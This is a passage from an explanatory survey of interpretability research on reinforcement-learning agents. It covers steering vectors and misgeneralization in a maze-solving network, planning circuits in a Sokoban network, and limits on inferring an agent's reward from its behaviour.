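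But adding the cheese vector, with α = +1, had almost no effect, whereas adding a general desire for cheese should have made the mouse seek cheese more strongly. Grietzer suggested that the vector instead affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then hide the cheese, and adding it would change little because the network already detects the cheese.

Two other tests support this explanation. The vector from one maze worked in another maze with different walls if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, but failed when the cheese was farther away. In several mazes, the mouse behaved the same after the subtraction as it did with the cheese removed from the maze. The match wasn't exact in every maze, so hiding the cheese is only a good approximation of what the subtraction does.

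A commenter on the forum post noted that subtracting the cheese from the input image would simply erase it, and expected the same at later layers as long as the network was still mostly decoding the image. On this view, the network would begin to plan its moves at the first layer where the subtraction no longer had this effect. The team had tried the subtraction at every available layer and kept the one where the effect looked interesting.

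Turner then looked for a second vector. Earlier attempts had failed, but Grietzer had since noticed that the mouse was more attracted to the top right when a passage led all the way to the corner of the grid. The new vector compares the original maze m with an edited maze m⁺ in which the team had opened such a passage, leaving the cheese where it was:

v_top-right = A(m⁺, c, p₀) − A(m, c, p₀)

(The formula in the main text of the paper has the two mazes the other way round and removes the cheese from one of them. This version follows the paper's appendix and Turner's own description.)

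Adding the top-right vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner. In the maze where it normally settled in a dead end below the corner, it now reached the corner. Adding half the vector had a minor effect there, and adding twenty times the vector made the mouse's moves senseless. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though a vector from a small maze could send the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

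The asymmetry is reversed for the top-right vector, because subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network keeps track of the priority of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. If that explanation were complete, subtracting the vector should lower the priority, and Turner admits not knowing why it doesn't. An analyst can strengthen the corner-seeking by adding the vector, but this doesn't identify where the network represents the corner. The team found no channels for the corner comparable to the 11 for the cheese.

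Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on nearly all of them. Network 1 never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to subtract, and the result for network 2 was ambiguous. With network 6, adding the vector did make the mouse seek the cheese more in the one maze Turner mentions. The asymmetry may therefore be specific to some networks rather than a general fact about how they represent cheese.

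Turner conjectured from these results that adding and subtracting activations might also change traits such as niceness in language models. Turner and others soon used the method to steer GPT-2 and Llama 2, and it became better known for its use in language models than in mazes.

### Where the mouse's route goes wrong

The 11 channels track the cheese's location even when it is in a part of the maze where the mouse ignores it. So the mistake, if it is one, must come later in the network. A student project published in July 2023 looked for it in the last convolutional layer, just before the layers that output the action probabilities.

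The student made two mazes that differed by a single wall. The way to the cheese was up in the first maze and to the right in the second. Channel 121's activations added up to 36.7 in the first and 1.9 in the second. In other mazes too, a high total usually meant the way to the cheese was up. Channel 73 did the same for right, and several other channels seemed to correspond to other directions.

The student then took large mazes, put the mouse on the decision square, and kept the cases where channel 73 had a total above 30:

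| Position of the cheese | Way to the cheese was right | Mouse went right |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the training region | 98% | 98% |
| Outside the training region | 33% | 98% |

The final layers responded to the channel in the same way in both sets of mazes, but the sets differed in whether the channel pointed to the cheese. In most of the other cases outside the training region, the route to the corner went right. During training, the routes to the cheese and to the corner were nearly always the same for most of the way, so a channel that sometimes responded to the corner would rarely have kept the mouse from its reward.

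To check that the channel for "up" affected the mouse, the student set it to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is seldom useful. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, compared with 40% for the original network. This is direct evidence that the channel was causing the mouse to go the wrong way in those mazes. The student chose mazes where losing "up" would help, so zeroing the channel is not a general fix. The two rows of the table also differ in distance to the cheese, not just in training region, since decision squares tend to be closer to the cheese inside that region.

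The project narrowed the location of the misgeneralization to the layers between the middle of the network and its last convolutional layer, where a fairly reliable record of the cheese's location becomes a less reliable set of directions. It did not explain how the network turns the location into directions, or why those directions sometimes lead to the corner.

### What readers predicted

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023), Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked readers to give probabilities for a list of possible findings before the team released any, because results like these can seem obvious once published. The team had already finished its first round of experiments, and it included some questions only to avoid giving away what it had found.

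Five readers answered most of the questions. The outcomes here come from the team's later publications:

| Question | Readers' probabilities | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Can an edit cut the mouse's cheese-getting by 90% while mostly preserving its corner-getting? | 50–70% | Probably yes: subtracting the cheese vector cut the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 |
| Can an edit to at most 0.01% of activations send the mouse to a range of places in at least 75% of mazes? | 1–40% | Unclear: editing one activation often works, but the team gave no success rate of this kind |
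| Will the team conclude that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part? | 60–85% | Yes |
| Does the network plan with a single objective? | 0.5–80% | The team concluded that it has several goals |
| Do some activations that steer the mouse have an obvious meaning? | 15–99% | Yes, in channel 55 |

Most readers correctly predicted that the mouse would head for the top right and divert to the cheese when the cheese was close enough. They were less sure that a tiny edit could redirect it, and one thought it 75% likely that no hand edit of any size would meet the standard in the second row.

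Another reader was 75% confident that the team would find no easy edit that sent the mouse to the top-left or bottom-right of very large mazes at least a third of the time. When asked later, a team member guessed, without measuring it, that editing about 11 activations would work 50% of the time for the top-left and 14% for the bottom-right. If those guesses are right, the reader was wrong about the top-left and right about the bottom-right.

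In the regression, the straight-line distance between the cheese and the top-right square kept a consistent sign, but the number of steps between them did not. One reader had reasonably expected both to matter, giving a 92% chance that, with other factors held equal, the mouse would be more likely to take the cheese when the cheese was fewer steps from that square, and a 90% chance that the same would hold for straight-line distance.

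The exercise is a poor measure of how predictable the study was, because there were so few readers and the team judged the outcome of the more theoretical questions. It is most useful for showing which findings people disagreed about in advance. Estimates varied most for activations with an obvious meaning, and both extremes came from one reader, who gave 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted and 15% if the question was about what reaches the final layers. The same reader gave only about 12% to changing the mouse's aim without harming its maze-solving, if the change had to be more than an edit to where it perceives the cheese.

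### A belief about the cheese or a motivation to get it

The same distinction became the main objection to the study. Mini and colleagues had described channel 55 as part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", but a commenter on the forum post asked why it wasn't simply the agent's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the most obvious thing that should change in the agent is its record of the cheese's location, and channel 55 does change with that location. Editing such a record can send the agent to the wrong place without changing its goal.

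The team gave two replies. The first was that the network records the cheese's location in several channels and uses them differently. Editing channel 88 had about the same effect as editing channel 55, but editing channel 42 affected the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. Each channel could therefore feed a slightly different cheese-seeking process, active under slightly different conditions. A network that simply stored a belief about the cheese's location would not need several versions of it with different effects on behaviour. However, the team had only preliminary evidence of how later layers use these channels, and several partial detectors of the same object could also produce such differences.

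The second reply relied on the team's definition of "motivation." They defined a cheese-seeking motivation as whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a location that tracks the cheese when the maze contains any. Channel 55 is part of that computation, so editing it changes the motivation. Any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations, so one of these operations viewed alone will often not look like wanting.

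The commenter accepted that motivations must be built from simpler parts but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a maze, a false belief about the cheese has a predictable result. A more capable agent makes complicated plans, and there may be no reliable way to choose a false belief that would make it put all the red balls in a blue basket. An analyst would instead want to find and change the agent's values. The team agreed that redirecting a highly capable AI through edits like theirs was not very practical, and said they were more interested in how training shapes what an agent pursues.

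Most of the evidence suggests that channel 55 records the cheese's location. The cheese vector depends on where the cheese is, subtracting it resembles hiding the cheese, and adding it doesn't make the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly. A mouse trained to avoid cheese would also need to know where the cheese was, and could have a channel that looked just like channel 55. To tell the two mice apart, an analyst would have to find out what the later layers do with the channel. The single-activation edit does this indirectly, since the mouse goes towards the marked location. The evidence of attraction therefore comes from the mouse's moves, and the channel alone shows only where the target is in a particular maze.

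Belief and motivation are hard to separate further in this network because the mouse only ever uses the cheese's location to go to the cheese. A clearer test would need an agent that uses the same information for different purposes, such as approaching an object at one time and avoiding it at another. The analyst could then look for something that changes when the purpose changes and the object stays where it is.

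### What a blind analyst could have repeated

Mini and colleagues knew the task in detail. They knew that the pictures showed mazes, which pixels represented the cheese, the mouse and the walls, and what each action did. They knew that the agent was rewarded for reaching the cheese and that the cheese had always been near the top-right corner in training. They also knew from the work of Langosco and colleagues that such agents could pursue the corner instead. They could generate as many mazes as they liked and edit them by hand.

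A blind analyst would have had none of this and would have found even the outputs puzzling. Of the 15 actions, three move the mouse left in the maze, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and seven do nothing.

| Step | Could a blind analyst repeat it? |
|---|---|
| Predicting the mouse's choice from distances in the maze | No, because it requires mazes and knowledge of what is in them |
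| Computing the cheese and top-right vectors | No, because it requires pairs of mazes with one chosen difference |
| Picking out the 11 channels | No, because it requires moving the cheese and watching what follows it |
| Swapping activations between inputs | Yes, but not while controlling where the cheese is |
| Raising one activation | Yes, but only to see which output numbers change, not where a mouse would go |
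| Finding late channels that favour one action | Partly: the analyst could link channels to output numbers, but not to directions such as "up" |

With the remaining steps, the analyst could still tell from the layout of the weights that the network treats its input as a picture. They could then raise activations one at a time and find that the same channel favours different outputs depending on the position of the raised activation, which might suggest that the network steers towards something with a location. But none of the team's experiments shows that anyone could work out from this that the environment is a maze, much less that the target is cheese.

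An analyst who had the mazes but did not know the reward would have been in a much better position, because none of the tests inside the network used the reward. They used pictures with one thing changed, which anyone with the maze editor could have made. Such an analyst could have removed the cheese, seen that the mouse behaved differently, and carried on much as the team did. Guessing that the cheese mattered would have been easy, however, because a maze contains only walls, open squares, the mouse and the cheese.

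## 2024–2026: plans and movement rules inside a Sokoban network

Mini and colleagues found where the maze network records the cheese's location, but not how the network turns that location into a route. Researchers understand more about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They have traced much of the computation from the picture of a level to the agent's next move and found some of the game's rules in the weights.

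### The game and the network

A Sokoban player moves one square at a time around a walled room and tries to get every box onto a target. Moving into a box pushes it one square, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI, a research organization in Berkeley, trained an agent on 900,000 generated levels. Each level has four boxes and four targets in an 8-by-8 area. The agent gains 1 for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing one off, gains 10 for finishing the level and loses 0.1 at every step. Solving a level in 30 steps without pushing a box off a target therefore earns 4 + 10 − 3 = 11.

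The network is a deep repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is recurrent, meaning it carries activations over from one move to the next, whereas the maze network starts afresh with every picture. The version in these studies, DRC(3,3), has three main layers and runs through them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. Every layer has 32 channels, and every channel has one activation for each square of the level, so the network's memory is a stack of 96 maps of the level. It has 1.29 million weights, about a third as many as the maze network.

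The agent was trained model-free, meaning it had no built-in component for predicting what a move would do. It still solved 99.3% of new levels of the kind it had trained on and 76.6% of a set of medium-difficulty levels.

The layouts vary, but the rules and the reward are the same in every level. The agent has to apply the rules in rooms it has never seen, so its network is a good place to look for them. But the network is poorly suited to testing whether an analyst could tell one rule or goal from another, because there is no matching network trained on different rules, such as pulling boxes instead of pushing them. The researchers also didn't build levels that would distinguish the goal from possible proxies.

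### Decoding a plan

To find out whether such an agent plans, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC(3,3) agent. They expected a planning agent to represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They let the agent play each level to the end to get the correct values, then trained linear probes to predict those values from the agent's activations.

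A probe given only the 32 activations for one square in the middle layer had an F1 score between 0.91 and 0.93 for each push direction. F1 reaches 1 only if the probe finds every case and gives no false alarms. Probes trained on the picture itself scored 0.42 at most, even when they were also given the eight neighbouring squares. The network must therefore have done most of the computation needed to work out where the boxes would go.

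Bush and colleagues also used probes to reject the alternative guess that the agent stores a list of its next moves. Probes for the agent's move one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better with activations than with the picture. The plan seems to be a map of arrows that doesn't specify the order of moves. The method depends on researchers thinking of the right question to test. In another game, Mini PacMan, their first guess failed, and the probes worked only after the researchers limited the question to the next 16 steps.

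To test whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues edited them. They made 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box to its target. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and added an arrow at the start of the long route, pointing along it. The agent then solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases for walking and 56–81% for pushing, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in 28–34% and 4–32% of cases.

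These levels were handmade and simple. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test on the hardest standard levels, using a probe that predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing the arrow for a box changed the agent's action as intended 49.3% of the time. The edits tended to fail when they would have sent the box somewhere it could not leave. The success rate rose to 82.5% when the team tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked.

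The probe for the agent's own steps had a respectable F1 score of 0.72, but editing the activations it read changed the agent's action as intended in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% by a more generous count. Judged by decoding alone, the probe would have seemed much more useful than it was.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues had noticed that a DRC agent solves more levels if it receives the first picture several times before it can move. With six of these thinking steps, the FAR.AI agent's success rate on medium levels rose from 76.6% to 81.3%. The extra time mostly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), FAR.AI's plain-language account, describes a level that the agent makes unsolvable when it has no extra time. However,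 2.2% of levels went from solved to unsolved when the agent was given thinking steps.

The plan improves during this time. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and found that the arrows their probes decoded increasingly matched the agent's later moves. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the time the probes could first decode its arrows well.

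The FAR.AI agent also gives itself time to plan by sometimes walking in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step carries a penalty of 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found that giving the agent six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early loops. They also retrained the agent with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent stood still, while the total time it spent looping and waiting stayed about the same. The agent's plan improved faster during loops than at comparable moments outside them, so planning explains the loops better than indifference to wasted steps, which the agent's moves alone might suggest.

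### Channels that hold the route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues on the FAR.AI team returned to the same network and found that they could read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into groups, calling 59 of them **path channels**. For example, a strong activation at a square in the "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

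To test the labels, they edited each of the main groups at 10,000 moments of play and counted how often they could make the agent take a different action of their choice:

| Group | Channels | What it marks | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement (path) | 20 | Where a box will go from each square | 86.3% |
| Agent movement (path) | 10 | Where the agent will go from each square | 53.2% |
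| Combined (path) | 29 | Routes in two or more directions | Not given |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next action, spread over all squares | 4 | The agent's next move | 99.7% |
| Entity | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | Not given |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | Not given |

Editing the box and agent movement channels together worked in 88.1% of cases. The two highest scores are the least informative, because channels that hold the next move are almost part of the output. The score for box movement is more informative, and is slightly higher than the 82.5% for the earlier probe, which also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. The agent movement channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, which explains much of their lower score.

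Each direction has several channels, partly because a route may cross the same square twice. Short-term channels cover about the next 10 steps, and long-term channels cover moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. If one box must go right from a square and another must later go down from it, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. After the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel.

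### How the network builds a route

The kernels, the small grids of weights that connect channels at neighbouring squares, build these routes. Take a corner of a level with one box and one target, and follow only pushes to the right and pushes down:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A: box | B: floor | wall |
| C: floor | wall | wall |
| D: floor | E: floor | target |

This example assumes that the agent can always reach the side of the box it needs to push from, and uses made-up numbers to keep the arithmetic short. A kernel passes on 0.8 of a value when the route continues straight and 0.4 when it turns, and a wall has the value −2. The real network does these calculations in parallel, with many channels for each direction.

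1. The first layers put 1 in both the right and the down channel at A, where the box is. They also put 1 in the right channel at E, because a push to the right from there puts a box on the target.
2. Forward kernels extend the box's two possible routes. The right channel at B becomes 0.8, and so does the down channel at C. A backward kernel extends the route from the target in the opposite direction, so the right channel at D also becomes 0.8.
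3. A push down from C brings the box to D, where the route already goes right. A backward turn kernel therefore adds 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the down channel at C, which rises to 1.12. The route from the box has now met the route from the target.
4. The wall beside B has −2 in the right channel. The backward kernel passes −1.6 of this to B, where right falls from 0.8 to −0.8. It then passes −0.64 from B to A, where right falls from 1 to 0.36. The dead end has weakened the route that led to it.
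5. The backward kernel for down passes 0.8 × 1.12 ≈ 0.90 from C to A, where down rises from 1 to 1.90.
6. Right and down now compete at A. If each loses half of the other's value, right falls to −0.59 and down to 1.72, so only down remains active.

The surviving arrows are down at A, down at C, right at D and right at E, which take the box to the target. As in step 4, walls rule out the other options, such as turning down at B.

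Taufeeque and colleagues call step 4 pruning and compare it to backtracking in an ordinary search program, which gives up on a dead end and returns to the last junction. To test the competition in step 6 in the real network, they built a level with two equally good routes. Normally, the route with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two moves. When they deleted the kernels between the down and right channels, both routes stayed active.

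### Tests of the mechanism

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt the agent's performance more than erasing that of other channels. At each step, the team set the chosen channels' previous values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current picture.

| Channels erased | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
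| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row shows that the number of channels accounts for only part of the gap. The 10.5% doesn't mean that the other channels hardly matter, because this test concerns memory. The targets are visible in every picture, so the network can refill a target channel as soon as it is emptied.

In a more specific test, the team forced the negative values at walls to be positive in one level, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They then looked in 512 levels for moments when an arrow lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making that square positive kept the arrow from weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The team expected the lower figure because short-term channels also turn negative for other reasons, such as losing a competition.

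Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most of them clearly showed the competition between directions. The team labelled these channels with an automatic method that checks how well each channel predicts future moves. On the original network, this method agreed only moderately with the team's hand-made labels, with an F1 of 0.74 for the movement channels. The similarity across the five networks is good evidence that this design reliably learns this solution to Sokoban, but it doesn't show whether other designs do. Both groups found signs of plans in a ResNet, a network without memory between moves, but nobody has traced how it builds them.

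The team also used the mechanism to repair a failure. After replacing the output layers, which accept only one room size, they could run the network on rooms far bigger than those in training. The network failed on a 40 by 40 level because the arrows faded after 10 to 15 squares. Scaling up the kernels that update the memory let the plan reach further, and the agent solved the level. The paper's main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but according to the appendix, the level needed 1.2, and at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.

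Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason. In one level, the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other.

### The rules of the game in the weights

Some of what the Sokoban network has learned comes close to a general record of the game's rules. In the "box right" channel, the forward kernel passes a value from each square to the square on its right, which is where a push to the right sends a box. The weights therefore contain a small piece of a transition model, a description of how each action changes the environment. A 2025 theorem gives a general reason to expect such models in competent agents, but in this network analysts can identify the weights that encode part of one.

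The network's design partly explains this. A convolutional layer uses the same kernel at every square, so any rule it learns applies to the whole room. The kernels are only three squares wide, so information has to travel one square at a time. Training determined which channel passes its values in which direction, and this assignment encodes the rule.

The weights reflect at least two other rules. One is that walls stop boxes, which the network implements with the negative values. The other is that the agent must stand behind a box to push it. One of the channels for the agent moving down copies its values from a channel for boxes moving down, but shifts them up by one square, to where the agent stands when it pushes a box down. In a game where the agent pulled boxes, it would have to stand on the other side, so one would expect the opposite shift. Comparing networks trained on the two games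 would be a good test of whether analysts can read a rule they do not already know, but these studies cover only one game.

The kernels describe only where a push sends one box. A complete set of rules would also have to predict, for example, what happens when two boxes are in a row.

The diversity hypothesis of Hilton's team suggests that anything that is the same in every level should be hard to read. Sokoban's rules never vary, yet some of them can be read from this network. This doesn't directly contradict the hypothesis, which is about features in the activations. The readable features here are routes, which differ in every level, and the fixed rules are in the weights that connect them. The result does suggest that an analyst looking for a fixed rule should examine the connections between features as well as the features.

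### What the target channels reveal about the goal

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a channel that marks the four targets with an F1 of 0.98, and another that marks the boxes and targets still to be matched with an F1 of 0.93. They also trained sparse autoencoders on the network, but every feature they could interpret was already present in a single channel, usually at least as clearly as in the autoencoder.

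On its own, a target channel reveals no more about the goal than the maze network's channel 55. But the Sokoban work also traces how the network uses the targets' locations. The first layers start routes at the targets, backward kernels extend these routes towards the boxes, and the agent follows the completed routes. Some part of this chain would have to be different in an agent that kept boxes off the targets. The chain shows, for a small network, how a record of a location comes to attract the agent, which the maze study left open.

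Bush and colleagues found further evidence that the network plans by connecting boxes to targets. It formed such routes in levels with five or six boxes, and even in levels where they had removed the character it controls, so no plan could be carried out. In some of the levels without the character, the plan later faded, and they could not explain why.

The step penalty is harder to find. The agent lost 0.1 reward per step in training, but Taufeeque and colleagues did not find weaker arrows on longer routes. The network usually picks the shorter route because each kernel extends a route by one square at a time, so the shorter one is usually complete first. To show this, they started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The agent took the longer one. When the longer route needed three more squares and the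 shorter one two, it took the shorter one.

An analyst who read only the path channels would therefore identify the main goal but miss part of the training reward, the penalty for each step. The agent does prefer short routes in ordinary levels, but this preference comes from how fast the routes grow, not from a number representing that penalty. The network's separate value estimate may still account for the penalty, perhaps by counting the active squares in the path channels.

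### An optimizer with a goal the analysts already knew

In their 2026 talk on this work, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say their long-term aims are to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. They use "optimizer" to mean an algorithm that considers many plans and picks the best according to some criterion. An optimizer that training produces inside a network is usually called a mesa-optimizer, and the concern is that its goal may differ from the one the network was trained for.

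On the first aim, they conclude that the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimizer. The FAR.AI team had already called it one in the forum version of *Pacing Outside the Box*, when they released the network. Their 2024 paper nevertheless reported, with low confidence, that the network does not explicitly search by comparing several plans and choosing the best. Their probes had found neither several plans at once nor a value for each plan. The path channels later showed competing routes in the same network. The earlier negative result was therefore partly due to the limits of the method, which is a reason for caution about similar negative results elsewhere.

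Whether the network is an "optimizer" depends on how strictly the word is defined. It compares routes, but it picks the one with the stronger activation, which in the 13-square case was not the better route. A network can also count as an optimizer and still have a narrow range of goals. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler network, from the start of the same line of research, that can connect any two points in a maze. Its author considers it technically a learned optimizer, but with too limited a range of possible goals to be very useful for studying more capable ones. The Sokoban network is more sophisticated, but the only goal anyone has found in it is to bring boxes to targets.

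Progress on the second aim is harder to judge, because the analysts already knew the goal and used their knowledge of the game at nearly every step. They named the channels by comparing them with where boxes and agents later went. Many channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the room, and they measured these shifts by fitting each channel to known objects and future moves. Even the automatic labels for the four other networks required a record of future box movements. The work shows that a network can represent a goal it pursues and some environment rules in a readable form, and how much detail an informed analyst can recover. It doesn't show that the same analysts could have found the goal without knowing it beforehand.

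Still, a partly informed analyst would have more to work with here than in the maze network. Suppose the analyst knew only that the input was a grid of coloured squares and that the four outputs were moves in four directions. The team's combined kernels for the first layers show which colours start a route: brown for boxes, red for targets and green for the agent. The extension kernels show that routes grow one square at a time and that some colours block them. From these weights, the analyst might conclude that the network's goal is to bring brown squares to red ones, which is nearly right. Taufeeque and colleagues did not attempt this, since they found the path channels first and then read the weights between them. In their talk, they suggest the network as a possible test case for automated interpretability. Such an attempt would be easy to score because the answer is known.

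## 2025: how much an agent's behaviour alone reveals

The maze and Sokoban researchers all examined the agents' internals. Other researchers try to infer an agent's goal from its actions alone, and by 2025 they had produced exact results on how much an observer can learn this way. These results also matter for reading networks, because anyone who has the weights can compute the agent's actions.

### Many rewards fit one policy

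Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an agent's behaviour, usually assuming that the behaviour is optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. There are many such rewards, a problem the paper called degeneracy.

Take a corridor of four squares, numbered from left to right. The agent can press left, right, up or down, and pressing towards a wall leaves it where it is. It presses right on every square, including the last. At least two rewards explain this:

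- "reach the right end", which pays 1 for every step that ends on square 4
- "move right", which pays 1 for every press of right, even against a wall

Suppose the agent counts a reward 0.9 times as much for each step of delay. Its expected total from each square is then:

| Reward | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reach the right end" | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| "Move right" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

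The agent can't do better by pressing anything else. For example, pressing left once on square 2 would lower the total from 9 to 7.29 under "reach the right end" and from 10 to 9 under "move right". No amount of watching the agent in this corridor would show an observer which reward is the true one.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's general condition for rewards that depend only on the square. A policy π is optimal for such a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

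(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each square, γ is the discount (0.9 in the corridor), I is the identity matrix, and P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between squares under the policy and under action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R lists the values of the squares, like a row of the table. The condition means that the policy's action leads to squares that are, on average, at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. Many rewards satisfy these inequalities, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good.

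A second layout separates the two explanations. The agent starts in a short dead end above the corridor, with a wall on its right, so it must go left, then down, then right to reach the corridor's right end. An agent with the "move right" reward would stay where it is and press against the wall. But "get as far as possible from the start" predicts the same route as "reach the right end" in both layouts, so ruling out that explanation would require a third layout.

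### Choosing the environments

Amin and Singh asked how much an observer could learn about an agent's reward from its behaviour by choosing the environments it acts in. Even then, the observer can never rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything. The observer also can never determine the scale of the reward or a constant added to the reward on every square. For example, rewards of (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) on four squares lead to the same behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh consider this difference a choice of units.

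An observer who can impose any rules of movement can provably remove all the other ambiguity, to any desired accuracy. The observer pairs up the squares. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other takes it to the partner square, so its choice shows which square it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the list of candidates for the best square. The same method finds the worst square.

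For every other square, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best square otherwise. The value of α at which the agent switches between the two options gives the reward of that square on a scale from worst to best. The number of environments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of squares and ε is the accuracy. For 100 squares and an accuracy of 0.01, the observer needs about 21 environments: seven to find the best square, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the gambles.

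In practice, an experimenter may only be able to move a maze's walls. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent walks to square x by the shortest route. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward at square y on the way. The agent's behaviour in two more mazes settles this. Its behaviour in the first shows that y is rewarding, and in the second it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. If the agent discounts by 0.8 per step, preferring y when it is seven steps closer means y is worth more than 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of x.

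They also tested this on 10 by 10 grids with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings they tried left an error of more than 5 on some square. They found it effective to choose a series of mazes, each expected to rule out as many of the remaining rewards as possible.

The proof assumes that the agent immediately behaves optimally in every new environment. A trained network usually can't do that. If a maze agent's moves suddenly began to teleport it, it would probably make mistakes, and the observer would interpret those mistakes as preferences.

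The proof also assumes that the reward depends only on the square. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, allow it to depend on the whole move, from state s by action a to state s′. This brings in another ambiguity, potential shaping:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. In the corridor, let Φ be the column number and start from the reward "reach the right end". A step from column 2 to column 3 then earns an extra 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, and a step back loses 1.2. These extra terms cancel along any route and always add up to −Φ of the starting square, so they don't change the best route in any layout, including the one with the dead end. Varied environments can therefore rule out a simple reward for moving right, but not this reward,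 which also pays extra for each step right.

### When the observer is wrong about the agent

To infer an agent's reward, an observer has to assume something about how the agent's preferences lead to its actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studied the three most common assumptions. The first is that the agent is optimal. The second, Boltzmann rationality, is that it picks better actions more often, with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the best total reward available after that action. The third, maximal causal entropy, is that it maximizes its reward plus a bonus for varied actions.

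Skalse and Abate call an assumption robust to a particular error if the observer still infers a reward equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if, for instance, they rank all policies in the same order. Let f be the observer's assumed rule for turning rewards into behaviour, and g the agent's real rule. Skalse and Abate proved that if f recovers an equivalent reward when it is correct, then it is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some t that changes every reward into an equivalent one.

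For example, suppose the observer of a Boltzmann-rational agent assumes β = 1 when it is really 2. The agent behaves just as an agent with β = 1 and doubled rewards would. Doubling the rewards changes nothing important, so the mistake is harmless.

Getting the discount wrong is more serious. If the agent that preferred the closer square y discounts by 0.95 instead of 0.8, its choice shows that y is worth more than 70% of x, rather than more than 21%. Similarly, an observer who assumes that the maze-solving mouse is optimal would see it often ignore cheese far from the corner and probably conclude that such cheese is worth less to it, when the network may simply be bad at pursuing cheese there.

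### Predicting an agent in a new environment

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's next action may not need to know its exact reward. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived limits on such predictions under strong assumptions. They assumed that the agent acts as if it had a causal model of the world and picks the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. They also assumed that the model is right about the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer is assumed to see the outcome of each decision there, including its utility, which lies between 0 and 1.

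Now suppose the new environment holds some variable Z at a fixed value z. Bellot and colleagues give the exact condition under which the observer can be sure that the agent will not choose decision d*. In the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing before it decides, there must be another decision d such that

p_d m_d − (p_d* m_d* + 1 − p_d*) > 0

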